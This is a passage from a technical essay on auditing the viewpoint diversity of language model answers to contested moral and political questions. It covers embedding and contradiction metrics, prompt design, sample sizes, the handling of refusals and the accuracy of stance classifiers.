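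The two measures moved in opposite directions when the researchers followed supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers:

| Questions | Opinions per output, before → after | Rise in the combined score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| International opinion surveys | 1.91 → 1.73 | 1.9 to 10.7 |
| Ethics | 1.38 → 1.32 | 3.2 to 18.5 |
| Ambiguous questions about social groups | 1.41 → 1.39 | 3.1 to 11.8 |

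The ranges in the right-hand column cover four models. The opinion counts are not identified by model, but the combined score rose in all four, so it rose in whichever model produced them. The falls in opinions are small, especially on the ambiguous questions, and have no error margins. Still, in a real training run, outputs came to contain fewer opinions while a diversity score based on words and sentence structure went up.

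The measures sometimes move together. When the training reward included the combined score, opinions per output also rose, reaching 2.07 on the survey questions.

### Training embeddings on stance

One possible repair is to increase g by teaching the embedding model to separate opposing opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with Kialo debates that they kept separate from the test debates. Part of their training used sets of three texts: a claim a, an argument s that supports it and an argument o that opposes it. The model's penalty for each set was

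max(d(a, s) − d(a, o) + m, 0)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a chosen margin. The penalty reaches zero once the opposing argument is farther from the claim than the supporting argument is, by at least m. The rest of the training used pairs, with penalties for agreeing texts that were far apart and opposing texts that were too close.

The method worked on new debates, but stronger training damaged the model's general sense of similarity. Ghafouri reports both effects:

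| Version of all-mpnet-base-v2 | Divergence between agreeing and opposing pairs | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| Light training | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Full training | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Light training adjusted only about 2% as many parameters as full training. If we again assume a bell curve, it widened the gap between the averages from less than a tenth of a standard deviation to a little under one standard deviation.

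However, the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of text. When Blair and colleagues tried this stance-trained model on their 11 sets of real opinions, it was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the original version. Their own training method, based on synthetic rewrites, raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy from 48.3% to 80.0% on the rewritten opinions but only from 65.2% to 68.6% on the real ones.

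Training can also make a model give too much weight to stance. Sparacino and colleagues reduced Qwen3-Embedding-8B's wrong-side retrievals from 39.7% to 2% by training it on arguments that matched the topic but took the wrong side. On a separate set of arguments, though, retrievals with the right stance and the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, which they call "topical collapse".

They partly fixed it by adding off-topic examples to the training data, and artificial arguments that reversed the stance but kept most of the wording. On their main evaluation set, off-topic retrievals with the right stance fell from 11.7% to 7.8%. The fix worked less well on the two smaller models. One of them, Instructor-XL, retrieved the wrong side 17.5% of the time after the original stance training and 31.4% after they added off-topic examples.

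If all the answers respond to the same question, losing information about the topic matters less for a diversity score than for a search engine. But a model that focuses too heavily on "for" and "against" might also place different reasons for the same stance close together. It would then be better at detecting the loss of a stance but worse at detecting the loss of viewpoints within it. None of these experiments tested this.

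Blair and colleagues got better results by adapting to each topic separately. They left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes to learn which combinations of its embedding values predicted agreement on that topic. Distances calculated from 20 such combinations were right 77.6% of the time on real opinions and 81.1% on the rewritten ones. The original embeddings therefore contained much of the information about stance, but other differences obscured it in ordinary cosine similarity. About 50 labelled comparisons per topic were enough to match their general-purpose training method.

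This approach is less appealing for a model audit because it needs labels. Someone who has labelled a random sample of answers can estimate the stance distribution directly from those labels, without embeddings. A topic-specific embedding could still help if there are many more answers than anyone can label.

### Counting contradictions

Another approach compares what the answers assert. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, proposed the NLI diversity score that Kirk and colleagues and the Olmo researchers later used. An NLI model compares every pair of answers in both directions. Each comparison adds 1 to the score for a contradiction, 0 for a neutral result, and −1 for an implication. A second version weights contradictions and implications by the model's confidence.

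A set of n answers has n(n − 1) comparisons, so raw totals are comparable only between sets of the same size. Set A from the meat example would probably score 4, because "Eating meat is wrong" contradicts "Eating meat is fine", the two sentences about killing animals contradict each other, and each contradiction counts in both directions. Set B would probably score about 0, so the contradiction score, unlike distinct-2, would rank the sets in the right order.

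The score can also respond more strongly than embedding spread. Suppose 30% of opposing pairs contradict each other, 10% of same-side pairs imply each other, and all other pairs are neutral. In a large set with an even split, the average score per comparison is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. If only one stance remains, it falls to −0.10. These percentages are invented, but they show why it helps to count most unrelated differences between answers as zero.

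Stasaski and Hearst tested the idea on casual conversation. In their most relevant test, people had written sets of five replies to each of 200 Reddit conversations. The writers always varied their wording, but only some sets also varied in content. The table shows how well each score's ranking matched the intended difference in content, with 1 as a perfect correlation:

| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
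| Human ratings | 0.63 |
| Contradictions, weighted by confidence | 0.62 |
| Contradictions, unweighted | 0.59 |
| Distance between sentence embeddings | 0.59 |
| Distinct-n | 0.34 |
| Contradictions, with neutral pairs counted as diverse | 0.24 |

The contradiction scores clearly beat distinct-n, but the confidence intervals for the two main versions overlapped with the one for embedding distance, so the result is weak evidence that counting contradictions improves on embeddings. The test also measured variety of content in small talk rather than the range of stances on a moral question.

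Moral disagreement is especially hard to detect because opposing arguments often don't contradict each other. "Slaughter causes needless pain" and "Livestock farming supports poor families" could both be true, so an NLI model should label them neutral, even though they usually appear on opposite sides of the debate. Four answers like these, two on each side, could score 0, the same as set B.

Answers on the same side can also contradict each other. One might oppose eating meat because animals have rights, while another might deny that animals have rights but oppose eating meat because of its effect on the climate. The score would count this disagreement as diversity. That is reasonable for a measure of viewpoints, but a high score therefore does not show that both stances are present.

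### When the usual metrics do detect a loss

Lexical scores and embedding spread do not have to miss the loss of a stance. The opposing sides of a debate often have their own vocabulary and concerns, and these disappear along with the stance. Suppose that a model gives these four answers about meat:

1. Eating meat is wrong.
2. Killing animals is wrong.
3. Humans evolved as hunters.
4. Steak dinners bring joy.

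Only the bigram "is wrong" occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 11/12, or 0.92. If the model drops the two defences of meat and gives each of the other answers twice, distinct-2 falls to 5/12, or 0.42, and stance entropy also falls.

Blair and colleagues compared each participant's own text in their deliberation data with the statements that person had voted on, then divided these pairs into five groups by cosine similarity. With all four embedding models, approval was roughly 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar group than in the least similar one. Embedding distance therefore carries some information about agreement in natural text, even if much of it comes from shared wording.

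Some contradictions are easy for embedding models to detect. Ghafouri tested the original all-mpnet-base-v2 on SemEval-2014, a standard collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence implies or contradicts the other. The divergence between the two kinds of pair was 3.5, compared with 0.004 for the Kialo arguments. Ghafouri suggests that the contradictions in SemEval-2014 are less subtle. An embedding score that detects simple contradictions may still fail on arguments about a moral question.

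The usual scores can also fall while the balance of stances stays the same, so a fall is as hard to interpret as a level result. If the model in the meat example still argued both sides but gave only "Eating meat is wrong" and "Humans evolved as hunters", twice each, distinct-2 would fall from 0.92 to 0.50 while stance entropy stayed at 1 bit.

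## Choosing the questions, the way of asking and the number of samples

A metric can score only the collected answers, so a viewpoint can be lost before scoring begins. The question may not elicit it, the answer format may exclude it, or the sample may be too small to contain it.

### Sources of questions

The questions have to be ones on which people really disagree, because unanimity on a settled question is not a loss. Opinion surveys are a common source, since they record how far people disagree. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* is one example. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) starts from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew Research Center survey questions with the answers of individual Americans, and ranks the questions by the gap between the parties:

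gap = ½ Σ |Dₐ − Rₐ|

Here Dₐ and Rₐ are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who chose answer a. The gap is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans supported assisted dying and everyone else opposed it, the gap would be 0.30.

The rule finds partisan questions but can miss questions that divide people within each party. If each party split evenly on assisted dying, the gap would be 0, even though the public would be evenly split. Ranking questions by the entropy of the whole population's answers would keep this question.

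Surveys also become outdated, and their fixed options can leave out positions that people hold. Ready-made political tests are even narrower. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, and voting advice websites typically use 20 to 65, all chosen by experts. To avoid relying on experts' choices, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses every motion voted on in a given period, which gives thousands of motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. This method still leaves out moral questions that never reach a parliament.

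Questions from real users are closer to what a deployed model has to answer. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, three framings of each and 3,916 templates for writing requests, all drawn from real conversations, into 2,490,576 prompts. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) uses 100 questions that allow several reasonable positions, selected from the chatbot conversations in WildChat. However, most of these questions have no survey data showing how a population would answer them, so there is often no reference distribution.

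A model can endorse both honesty and kindness, but a moral dilemma can force it to choose between them. For *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) wrote 18 dilemmas in which no law or contract settles the matter, the person concerned has the authority to decide, and the two options are similar in length and framing. These controls make the model's choice easier to interpret, but the dilemmas are artificial and few.

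### Forced choice and free text

In a forced-choice test, the model must pick one of the listed answers. This makes scoring easy and allows direct comparison with surveys, but forcing a choice can change the model's answer.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, made the best-known case against forcing models to choose an answer. They found 12 earlier papers that gave language models the Political Compass Test, and 10 of these used prompts meant to force a choice. The test offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. Röttger and colleagues gave the statements and options to ten models without forcing a choice. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked an option. A version of Mistral 7B picked one most often, for 75.8% of the statements.

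They then read 100 of the answers that had not picked an option. The model argued for both sides in 63 of them, argued for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. Forcing a choice would therefore mostly have replaced mixed answers with one-sided ones.

Two further experiments tested Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 with ten wordings of each prompt. The multiple-choice wordings differed only slightly, for example by asking for a "view" instead of an "opinion". The free-text prompts asked for a text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance.

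| Statements, out of 62 | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory answers across wordings, multiple choice | 14 | 23 |
| Contradictory answers across wordings, free text | 10 | 13 |
| Mostly "agree" in multiple choice but mostly "disagree" in free text | 23 | 19 |

No statement moved from disagreement to agreement. This could be because models tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, or because they tend to disagree when writing opinion pieces. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people are likely to use them, varying the prompts, and limiting any conclusion to the setting tested.

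These models are now old, but newer ones show the same sensitivity. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, ran the Political Compass Test on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 configurations and found that instruction wording, language and answer format all significantly influenced the results. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that fine-tuning can also shift scores significantly, and that politically neutral training text shifts them no differently from political text. So if a forced-choice score changes between model generations, the political content of the training data is not necessarily the cause.

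Forced choice can also make a model look balanced when its answers don't depend on what the options say. Researchers usually swap the order of the options in half the calls, so that a preference for the first or second position cancels out. Won and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 one dilemma 40 times, 20 with the options in each order, and it answered "B" every time. Because the swap changes which side "B" stands for, each side received 50% of the choices, which would give a stance entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

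Through the same subscription client, the model's usual letter stayed the same on 11 of the 18 dilemmas (61%) after the options were swapped. The share fell to 39% through the developer interface and to 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a set-up with little room for reasoning, kept its letter on all 18. Researchers using a forced-choice test should therefore report the results for each order separately before averaging them.

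*GYROval* (2026) reviews studies that disagree about whether forced choice makes opinions look stronger or weaker. Free text is the better main format for measuring viewpoint diversity because answers can be ambivalent, include reasons and, as *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) points out, express opinions outside the preset categories. The drawback is that someone must then label the stance of each answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both formats, with multiple choice for comparison and free text for realism. For value conflicts, *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a format between the two that allows more than two answers.

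### Describing opinions and producing them

Researchers can also ask a model to estimate how a population would answer. A good estimate is not evidence that the model's own answers vary.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a distribution from a model that had instructions to represent a particular group, such as Democrats. The model could state percentages for the options or write a sequence of 30 answers. Alternatively, the researchers could read off the probability it gave to each answer letter as its next word. The table shows the average total variation distance from the group's real answers, so lower is better:

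| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Probabilities of the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Spreading the answers equally over the options would score 0.363, better than any figure in the right-hand column. Across five models, the error was 9% to 44% higher for sequences than for stated percentages. Part of that difference comes from the small sample, because even 30 draws from the real distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

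Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) later found a much larger gap when each answer came from a separate call, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, they gave GPT-4o 100 Pew questions and 100 personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary respondents. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model stated the percentages directly. In a smaller test with 50 calls for each pair of persona and question, 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time.

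Training a raw model to be an assistant seems to widen this gap. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared raw and assistant versions of three open models, using another model to sort their free-text answers into survey options. For the largest, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the assistant version had a higher error than the raw version when it answered as respondents (0.427 against 0.274) but a lower one when it estimated the distribution (0.185 against 0.223). Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest estimation error, at 0.142.

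Current models still give answers that are too uniform. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6-sol eight policy questions, using 640 Korean personas. On one question about work and family, 100% of the personas chose the same side, compared with 61% of people in a national survey. The gap averaged 31 percentage points across the eight questions, and five other models did little or no better.

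An audit of viewpoint diversity should sample a model's answers, because those are what users receive. Asking the model what percentage of people hold each view can still help to locate a loss of diversity. If a later generation of the model argues for assisted dying every time but still estimates correctly that 40% of people oppose it, it has retained the information about disagreement and only stopped expressing it in its answers.

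### Many answers or one long answer

A set of answers can look less diverse because each answer covers more viewpoints. Suppose a raw model gives five short answers to a question, three yes and two no, and the finished assistant gives five long answers that each include arguments for both sides. Stance entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0, but every reader now sees both positions.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that this explains much of the apparent loss of diversity in assistants. They compared the raw and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, taking five answers to each question. On 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, the raw model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat model's averaged 412. The overlap in vocabulary between answers to the same question was twice as high for the chat model. Most of the chat model's answers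 gave arguments for both sides, while the raw model mostly answered yes or no.

For 50 open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether a chat answer covered the information in each raw answer. When the chat answer left something out, the missing material was usually unhelpful. They conclude that the model moved from distributional pluralism, where different answers give different views, to Overton pluralism, where each answer includes several views.

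The argument holds if the user wants an overview and the long answer presents the opposing views fairly. It fails if the user needs a speech, a recommendation or a decision, because the model then has to take a side and may take the same one every time. A long answer can also mention an objection only to dismiss it. If 100 long answers about assisted dying cite only choice, pain and pressure on the sick, they all omit the religious case against it.

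The experiment could easily have missed such an omission. A viewpoint that appears in 2% of the raw model's answers has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of five. GPT-4's helpfulness ratings might also have penalised unpopular views. At least one of the questions, about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, was not a moral one. Lake and colleagues caution that they did not examine viewpoints already missing from the raw model.

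One way to test the argument is to count the viewpoints in each answer and in the whole set. If each answer contains three viewpoints and 100 answers together contain the same three, asking again adds no new viewpoints. If the total is nine, the set contains three times as many viewpoints as any single answer. A later section explains how to score one answer for several viewpoints.

The right unit also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into eight types and defines a meaningful difference for each. Two answers to a mathematics problem should differ in method but not in result, two stories should differ in elements such as plot or setting, and two replies to a request for advice or opinions should differ in the views they express.

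Eleven people tested this scheme by judging whether pairs of answers differed meaningfully. Language models that judged the same pairs using the definition for the task had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority verdict. Embedding distance reached 0.78 and vocabulary 0.63. The advice and opinion category contained only 15 pairs, so the language models' perfect score there is weak evidence about how well they judge moral disagreement.

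### The number of samples

If a viewpoint appears in a share p of a model's answers, the probability that n independent answers all omit it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a viewpoint with a 2% share, there is about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that 100 answers all omit it. Solving 0.98ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = 148.3, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 149 answers.

| Share of answers | Chance of missing it in 20 | Chance of missing it in 100 | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
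|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | less than 0.01% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |

As a rule of thumb, the required number of answers is 3 divided by the viewpoint's share. By the same rule, a viewpoint that is absent from 100 answers could still have a true share as high as about 3%.

These numbers apply to each question separately, so an audit of 100 questions needs 14,900 answers per generation to find viewpoints with a 2% share. They also apply to one viewpoint at a time. If ten viewpoints each have a 2% share, 149 answers have only about a 60% chance of including all ten, and raising that chance to 95% takes 262 answers.

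Measuring a change in a viewpoint's share takes more answers than finding the viewpoint once. The standard error of a share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of answers. For an even split it is 0.08 with 40 answers, the number Won and colleagues used for each dilemma, so a measured 50% is compatible with anything from about 34% to 66%. If a viewpoint's share falls from 10% to 5% between two model generations, about 430 answers from each give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

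### Temperature and wording

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word, so repeated calls give essentially the same answer and can't be used to measure the spread of its possible answers. At 1, it samples from its unadjusted probabilities, and higher values make unlikely words more common.

Raising the temperature does little to restore lost opinions. Yao found that raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect on diversity, as did telling the model to consider diverse perspectives. However, the main measure was embedding distance, which can miss differences in stance. In the Korean study, the gap from the survey was still 31 points at temperature 1.

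Jang, Kim and Lee show why with a simpler task. They told GPT-4o to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time, and it answered "A" in all 200 calls. In such tasks, the log-probabilities of the two leading answers sometimes differed by 14 or more. Temperature divides this difference, and the result must be ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to produce a 70/30 split. For a difference of 14, the temperature would have to be about 17, but the maximum allowed was 2.

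Changing the prompt varies the answers more than raising the temperature does. On 20 survey questions, Jang, Kim and Lee measured the entropy of repeated answers from the same persona. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 added 0.10 bits. Varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt added 0.60 bits. Trivial changes such as extra spaces added almost nothing. Paraphrasing also increased the variety of free-text answers by an average of 1.4 bits on five tasks.

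A large sample from one prompt can miss viewpoints that appear with a different wording. Suppose a viewpoint appears in 20% of answers to one of ten wordings and never in answers to the other nine. Its overall share is 2%, but anyone who uses only one of those nine will never see it, however many answers they collect. Taking 15 answers to each of the ten wordings reduces the chance of missing it to 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%.

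However, variation between wordings can reflect instability rather than a range of considered positions. For example, a model might support assisted dying when asked for its "view" and oppose it when asked for its "opinion", so each user would still see only one side. It is therefore best to report the stance distribution for each wording as well as the pooled one. The wordings and temperature should match expected use and stay the same for every model generation, or a change in the set-up could look like a change in the model.

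### Refusals

Dropping refusals from the analysis can hide a fall in how often the model takes a stance. Suppose generation 0 gives 45 answers for a claim, 45 against and 10 refusals, and generation 5 gives 9 for, 9 against and 82 refusals. Without the refusals, both generations split evenly, but the share of users who receive any stance has fallen from 90% to 18%. The balance among the remaining answers can also be misleading if the model refuses more often when a prompt invites one side.

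Refusals should therefore stay in the stance distribution under the label "none", separate from the "mixed" answers that argue both sides. They also leave fewer answers that can reveal a viewpoint. If 40% of answers are refusals, a researcher who wants 149 substantive ones should expect to collect about 249.

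## Labelling the stance of each answer

Free-text answers need stance labels before anyone can count how many take each stance. People can rarely read all 14,900 answers per generation from the earlier example, so they usually label a sample and use a classifier to label the rest. The classifier's mistakes can cause the measurement to miss a stance that is still present or to include one that has disappeared.

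### The claim, the labels and the codebook

Labelling starts with writing down the claim. "Assisted dying" is too vague, because an answer might defend a patient's wish to die but oppose a law that lets doctors help. "The law should let doctors help terminally ill patients to die" removes the ambiguity. If possible, the claim should contain no negations or conditions. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested five AI systems on Chinese online conversations. All five labelled stances towards topics more accurately than stances towards full claims, and the researchers suspect that negations and qualifications in the claims are part of the reason.

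The next step is to fix the labels. Many stance datasets have only "for", "against" and "neutral", and the third covers texts with no stance, ambiguous texts and texts about something else. With chatbots, that label would absorb too much. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, a Washington Post test of six leading models found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both political sides in 93% of cases. Five labels keep such answers apart from silence:

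| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| for | supports the claim overall | Yes, dying people should have this choice. |
| against | opposes the claim overall | No, sick people would feel pressure to agree. |
| mixed | argues for both sides without settling on one | It would end some suffering, but it could put the weak at risk. |
| none | takes no side and makes no case | Some countries allow this and others ban it. |
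| refusal | declines to answer | I can't discuss this topic. |

Refusals count as "none" in the stance distribution, but they also get a separate label so that readers can tell whether a rise in "none" comes from refusals or from bland description.

A codebook is the set of written rules for borderline cases. For model outputs, the hardest distinction is between a one-sided answer with a caveat and a mixed answer. *IssueBench* separates them with a five-point scale: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, and only con. A text that praises capitalism throughout and ends with a brief mention of its risks is "mostly pro", because any mention of opposing arguments rules out "only pro".

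Codebooks also need proofreading. The published instructions for the *IssueBench* classifier describe a typical "mostly con" text but give it label 2, which means "mostly pro". The error apparently did little harm, since the classifier gave label 2 to only 3 of the 226 "mostly con" texts in the two test sets.

### Why sentiment is no substitute

Ready-made sentiment classifiers are easy to find, and researchers have often used them to estimate support for a claim. Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, compared sentiment with stance in 4,063 tweets that already had labels for both. On some topics, the two kinds of label gave opposite pictures of the debate:

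| Target | Sentiment | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 60% positive | 63% against |
| Climate change is a real concern | 50% negative | 59% for |

Over all five topics, about 35% of the tweets in favour of their target and 33% of those against it had a positive tone, so a positive tone is almost no help in identifying the side. Cramér's V between sentiment and stance was 0.12, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Aldayel and Magdy call this a strong indication that sentiment and stance are independent. With so many tweets, 0.12 is better evidence of a weak link than of no link, but the link is far too weak for sentiment to be used to measure stance. If a later generation of a model wrote more cheerfully without changing its views, a sentiment score would wrongly show rising support for every claim.

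### Human labels and automatic labels

At least two people should label the same sample independently, so that their agreement can show whether the codebook is clear. For *IssueBench*, two researchers labelled 500 model responses and disagreed on only 14, which gave a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97. A third researcher settled the disagreements. The annotators came from the team that wrote the codebook, so outsiders would probably agree less often.

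The sample also needs enough answers that take the rare stance. If 2% of answers oppose a claim, a random sample of 500 will include about ten of them, too few to estimate how often a classifier misses opposing answers. Researchers can add more by asking the audited models to argue the rare side.

They can then train a classifier on labelled texts or give the codebook to a language model as instructions. The usual measure of accuracy is F1, which they calculate separately for each label:

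F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For a given label, TP is the number of texts that correctly received it, FP is the number that wrongly received it, and FN is the number that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Li and colleagues compared recent systems on 3,006 English texts and 2,584 Chinese conversations. The figures are macro-F1 scores in percent:

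| System | English texts | Chinese conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 |
| Jev, built to choose between fixed options | 77.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on each dataset | 79.9 | 60.9 |

On the English texts, a small, old model trained for the task beat every newer model that wasn't. On the conversations, where a reply may only make sense given the earlier turns, the two strongest general models were well ahead. Li and colleagues switched reasoning off and gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 texts at a time, so the table may understate its ability. Labelling the English texts with GPT-5.6 cost $3.90. At that rate, 14,900 answers of the same length would cost about $19.

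The accuracy of stance labels depends on the prompt as well as the model. Cruickshank and Ng (2023), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification*, tested ten small open models on six sets of tweets and found that no model or prompt was best on all of them. On one dataset, the model UL2 scored 0.40 with the most basic kind of prompt, which asked for a stance without naming the target, and 0.68 with a prompt that named the target and explained the context. When a model's reply contained no usable label, or several, Cruickshank and Ng recorded it as neutral. In an audit, it is safer to record these replies as failures and run them again, because counting them as neutral makes a formatting problem look like a moderate stance.

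Newer models are also sensitive to the prompt. In the *IssueBench* tests, Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.61 and 0.79 depending on which of eight prompts it received. Researchers should therefore try several prompts on the human-labelled sample. The best score from many trials may be partly due to chance, so they should check it on new texts. *IssueBench* first tested 13 models with eight prompts each and chose Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 0.77. One of its researchers then labelled 900 new responses, and the same model and prompt scored 0.78 on them.

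### Errors on hedged and two-sided answers

A single accuracy score conceals which labels the classifier confuses. The *IssueBench* researchers published full error counts for both of their test sets, and these are especially useful because the texts are model outputs rather than tweets. The table merges "only" and "mostly", and shows how the classifier labelled the texts that people had put in each category:

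| Human label | Labelled for | Labelled neutral | Labelled against |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, first set | 95.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Neutral or ambivalent, first set | 18% | 58% | 24% |
| Against, first set | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| For, second set | 94% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Neutral or ambivalent, second set | 14% | 77% | 8% |
| Against, second set | 1% | 4% | 94% |

The classifier almost never confused the two sides and mistook only a few texts for refusals, but it often assigned a side to texts that had none. These errors can make a model's answers look more diverse than they are. Suppose that a model answers a question 100 times and every answer is evenly mixed. With the error rates from the first set, the classifier would label about 18 answers "for" and 24 "against", and the stance entropy would be about 1.4 bits instead of 0.

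Other classifiers make the opposite mistake and confuse pro with con. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) trained a classifier with 355 million parameters and tested it on topics absent from its training data. Its macro-F1 was 0.889, with 0.97 for neutral documents and about 0.85 for each side, and most of its errors swapped pro and con. It would be good for finding neutral texts but less reliable for deciding whether a small minority still exists, because swapped labels within a large majority can create a false minority. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in Jev, which confused pro and con in 373 of the Chinese conversations, compared with 101 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6.

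Some common scores leave out the difficult "none" category. In *StanceEval 2026*, Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) ran a competition on Arabic tweets and ranked entries by the average F1 for "favor" and "against". On tweets about women driving, the winner scored 0.90. Its average over all three labels was 0.66, which implies an F1 of only about 0.20 for "none". That figure is imprecise because only 34 of the 352 tweets had that label, but anyone relying on the 0.90 would greatly overestimate how well the system recognises texts without a stance. Albalawi and colleagues also suggest that this topic was hard because of sarcasm and conditional support, such as accepting the reform only under strict social rules. Careful answers about moral questions often include similar conditions.

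Classifiers can also be better at recognising one side than the other. In *PolitiSky24* (2025), DeepSeek-Chat-v3 correctly labelled Bluesky users' stances on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in 91% of the "against" cases, 76% of the "favor" cases and 67% of the rest. Such gaps distort a stance distribution even if overall accuracy, here 81%, looks acceptable. How often models answer "neutral" also varies. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) found that an older Llama model gave this answer so often that the model's reliability was in doubt.

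### IssueBench at full scale

After these checks, the *IssueBench* researchers applied their classifier to more than 25 million responses from ten models. They had started with 1.77 million real prompts and found 32,100 about political issues. They took their issues from these and their templates from the 8,700 that asked for help with writing. They used 1,000 of the 3,916 templates in the experiments. Each issue had a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".

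A model had a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its responses shared one of the six labels. With neutral wording, every model had a clear tendency on more than 70% of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues, and on 111 of these its responses consistently took a side. Its responses were nearly always positive about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, and mostly neutral about the ethics of abortion. The models are no longer current, but the result shows that answers can be one-sided even when the prompts vary widely in format and style.

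The other two wordings help to distinguish the stance a model takes by default from the stances it can take when asked. When prompted for each stance, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently negative texts on 197 issues and consistently positive ones on 167. A stance missing from the default answers may therefore still appear when the prompt asks for it.

For 20 issues, the researchers also had votes from visitors to iSideWith, a political quiz website. They scored each issue as the share in favor minus the share against, so scores run from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favor). On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly divided, at −0.04, while the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues. The voters were volunteers, so they may not represent either party well.

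The full design was larger than necessary for studying general tendencies. About 250 templates with one response each gave nearly the same stance distributions at roughly a twentieth of the cost. The smaller design is riskier for studying rare stances, because 250 answers have an 8% chance of missing a stance that makes up 1% of responses.

### Strength, reasons and values

The labels "for" and "against" alone would not show that a model had stopped giving moderate answers or stopped mentioning pain as a reason for assisted dying. More detailed labels can show these changes, but they lead to more errors.

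Draws and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy for their two-part label. They collected about seven crowd annotations for each tweet, took the median stance and compared it with expert labels. The F1 score was 0.97 with three stance categories but 0.53 with all seven points of the scale, so the median was almost always on the right side but often wrong about strength. Merging "only" and "mostly" in *IssueBench* had a similar but smaller effect, raising the classifier's macro-F1 from 0.77 to 0.88.

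Reasons were even harder to label. Two experts working independently reached an alpha of 0.58 on whether a tweet made a moral appeal, but below 0.07 for five of the seven kinds of reason. When crowd workers labelled the same tweet twice, they chose exactly the same reasons only 38% of the time. Draws and colleagues recommend at least six annotations per text, because one person often notices a reason that another misses.

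The benefit to readers is also less certain than the exploratory result described earlier suggests. In the planned test with 90 people, 56% judged the sets chosen with the detailed label to be more diverse, which could be due to chance. The clear result appeared only after the researchers recruited 110 more people and excluded one set with many extreme opinions. There are good grounds for labelling the reasons in an audit, but this experiment is not strong evidence that readers notice the difference.

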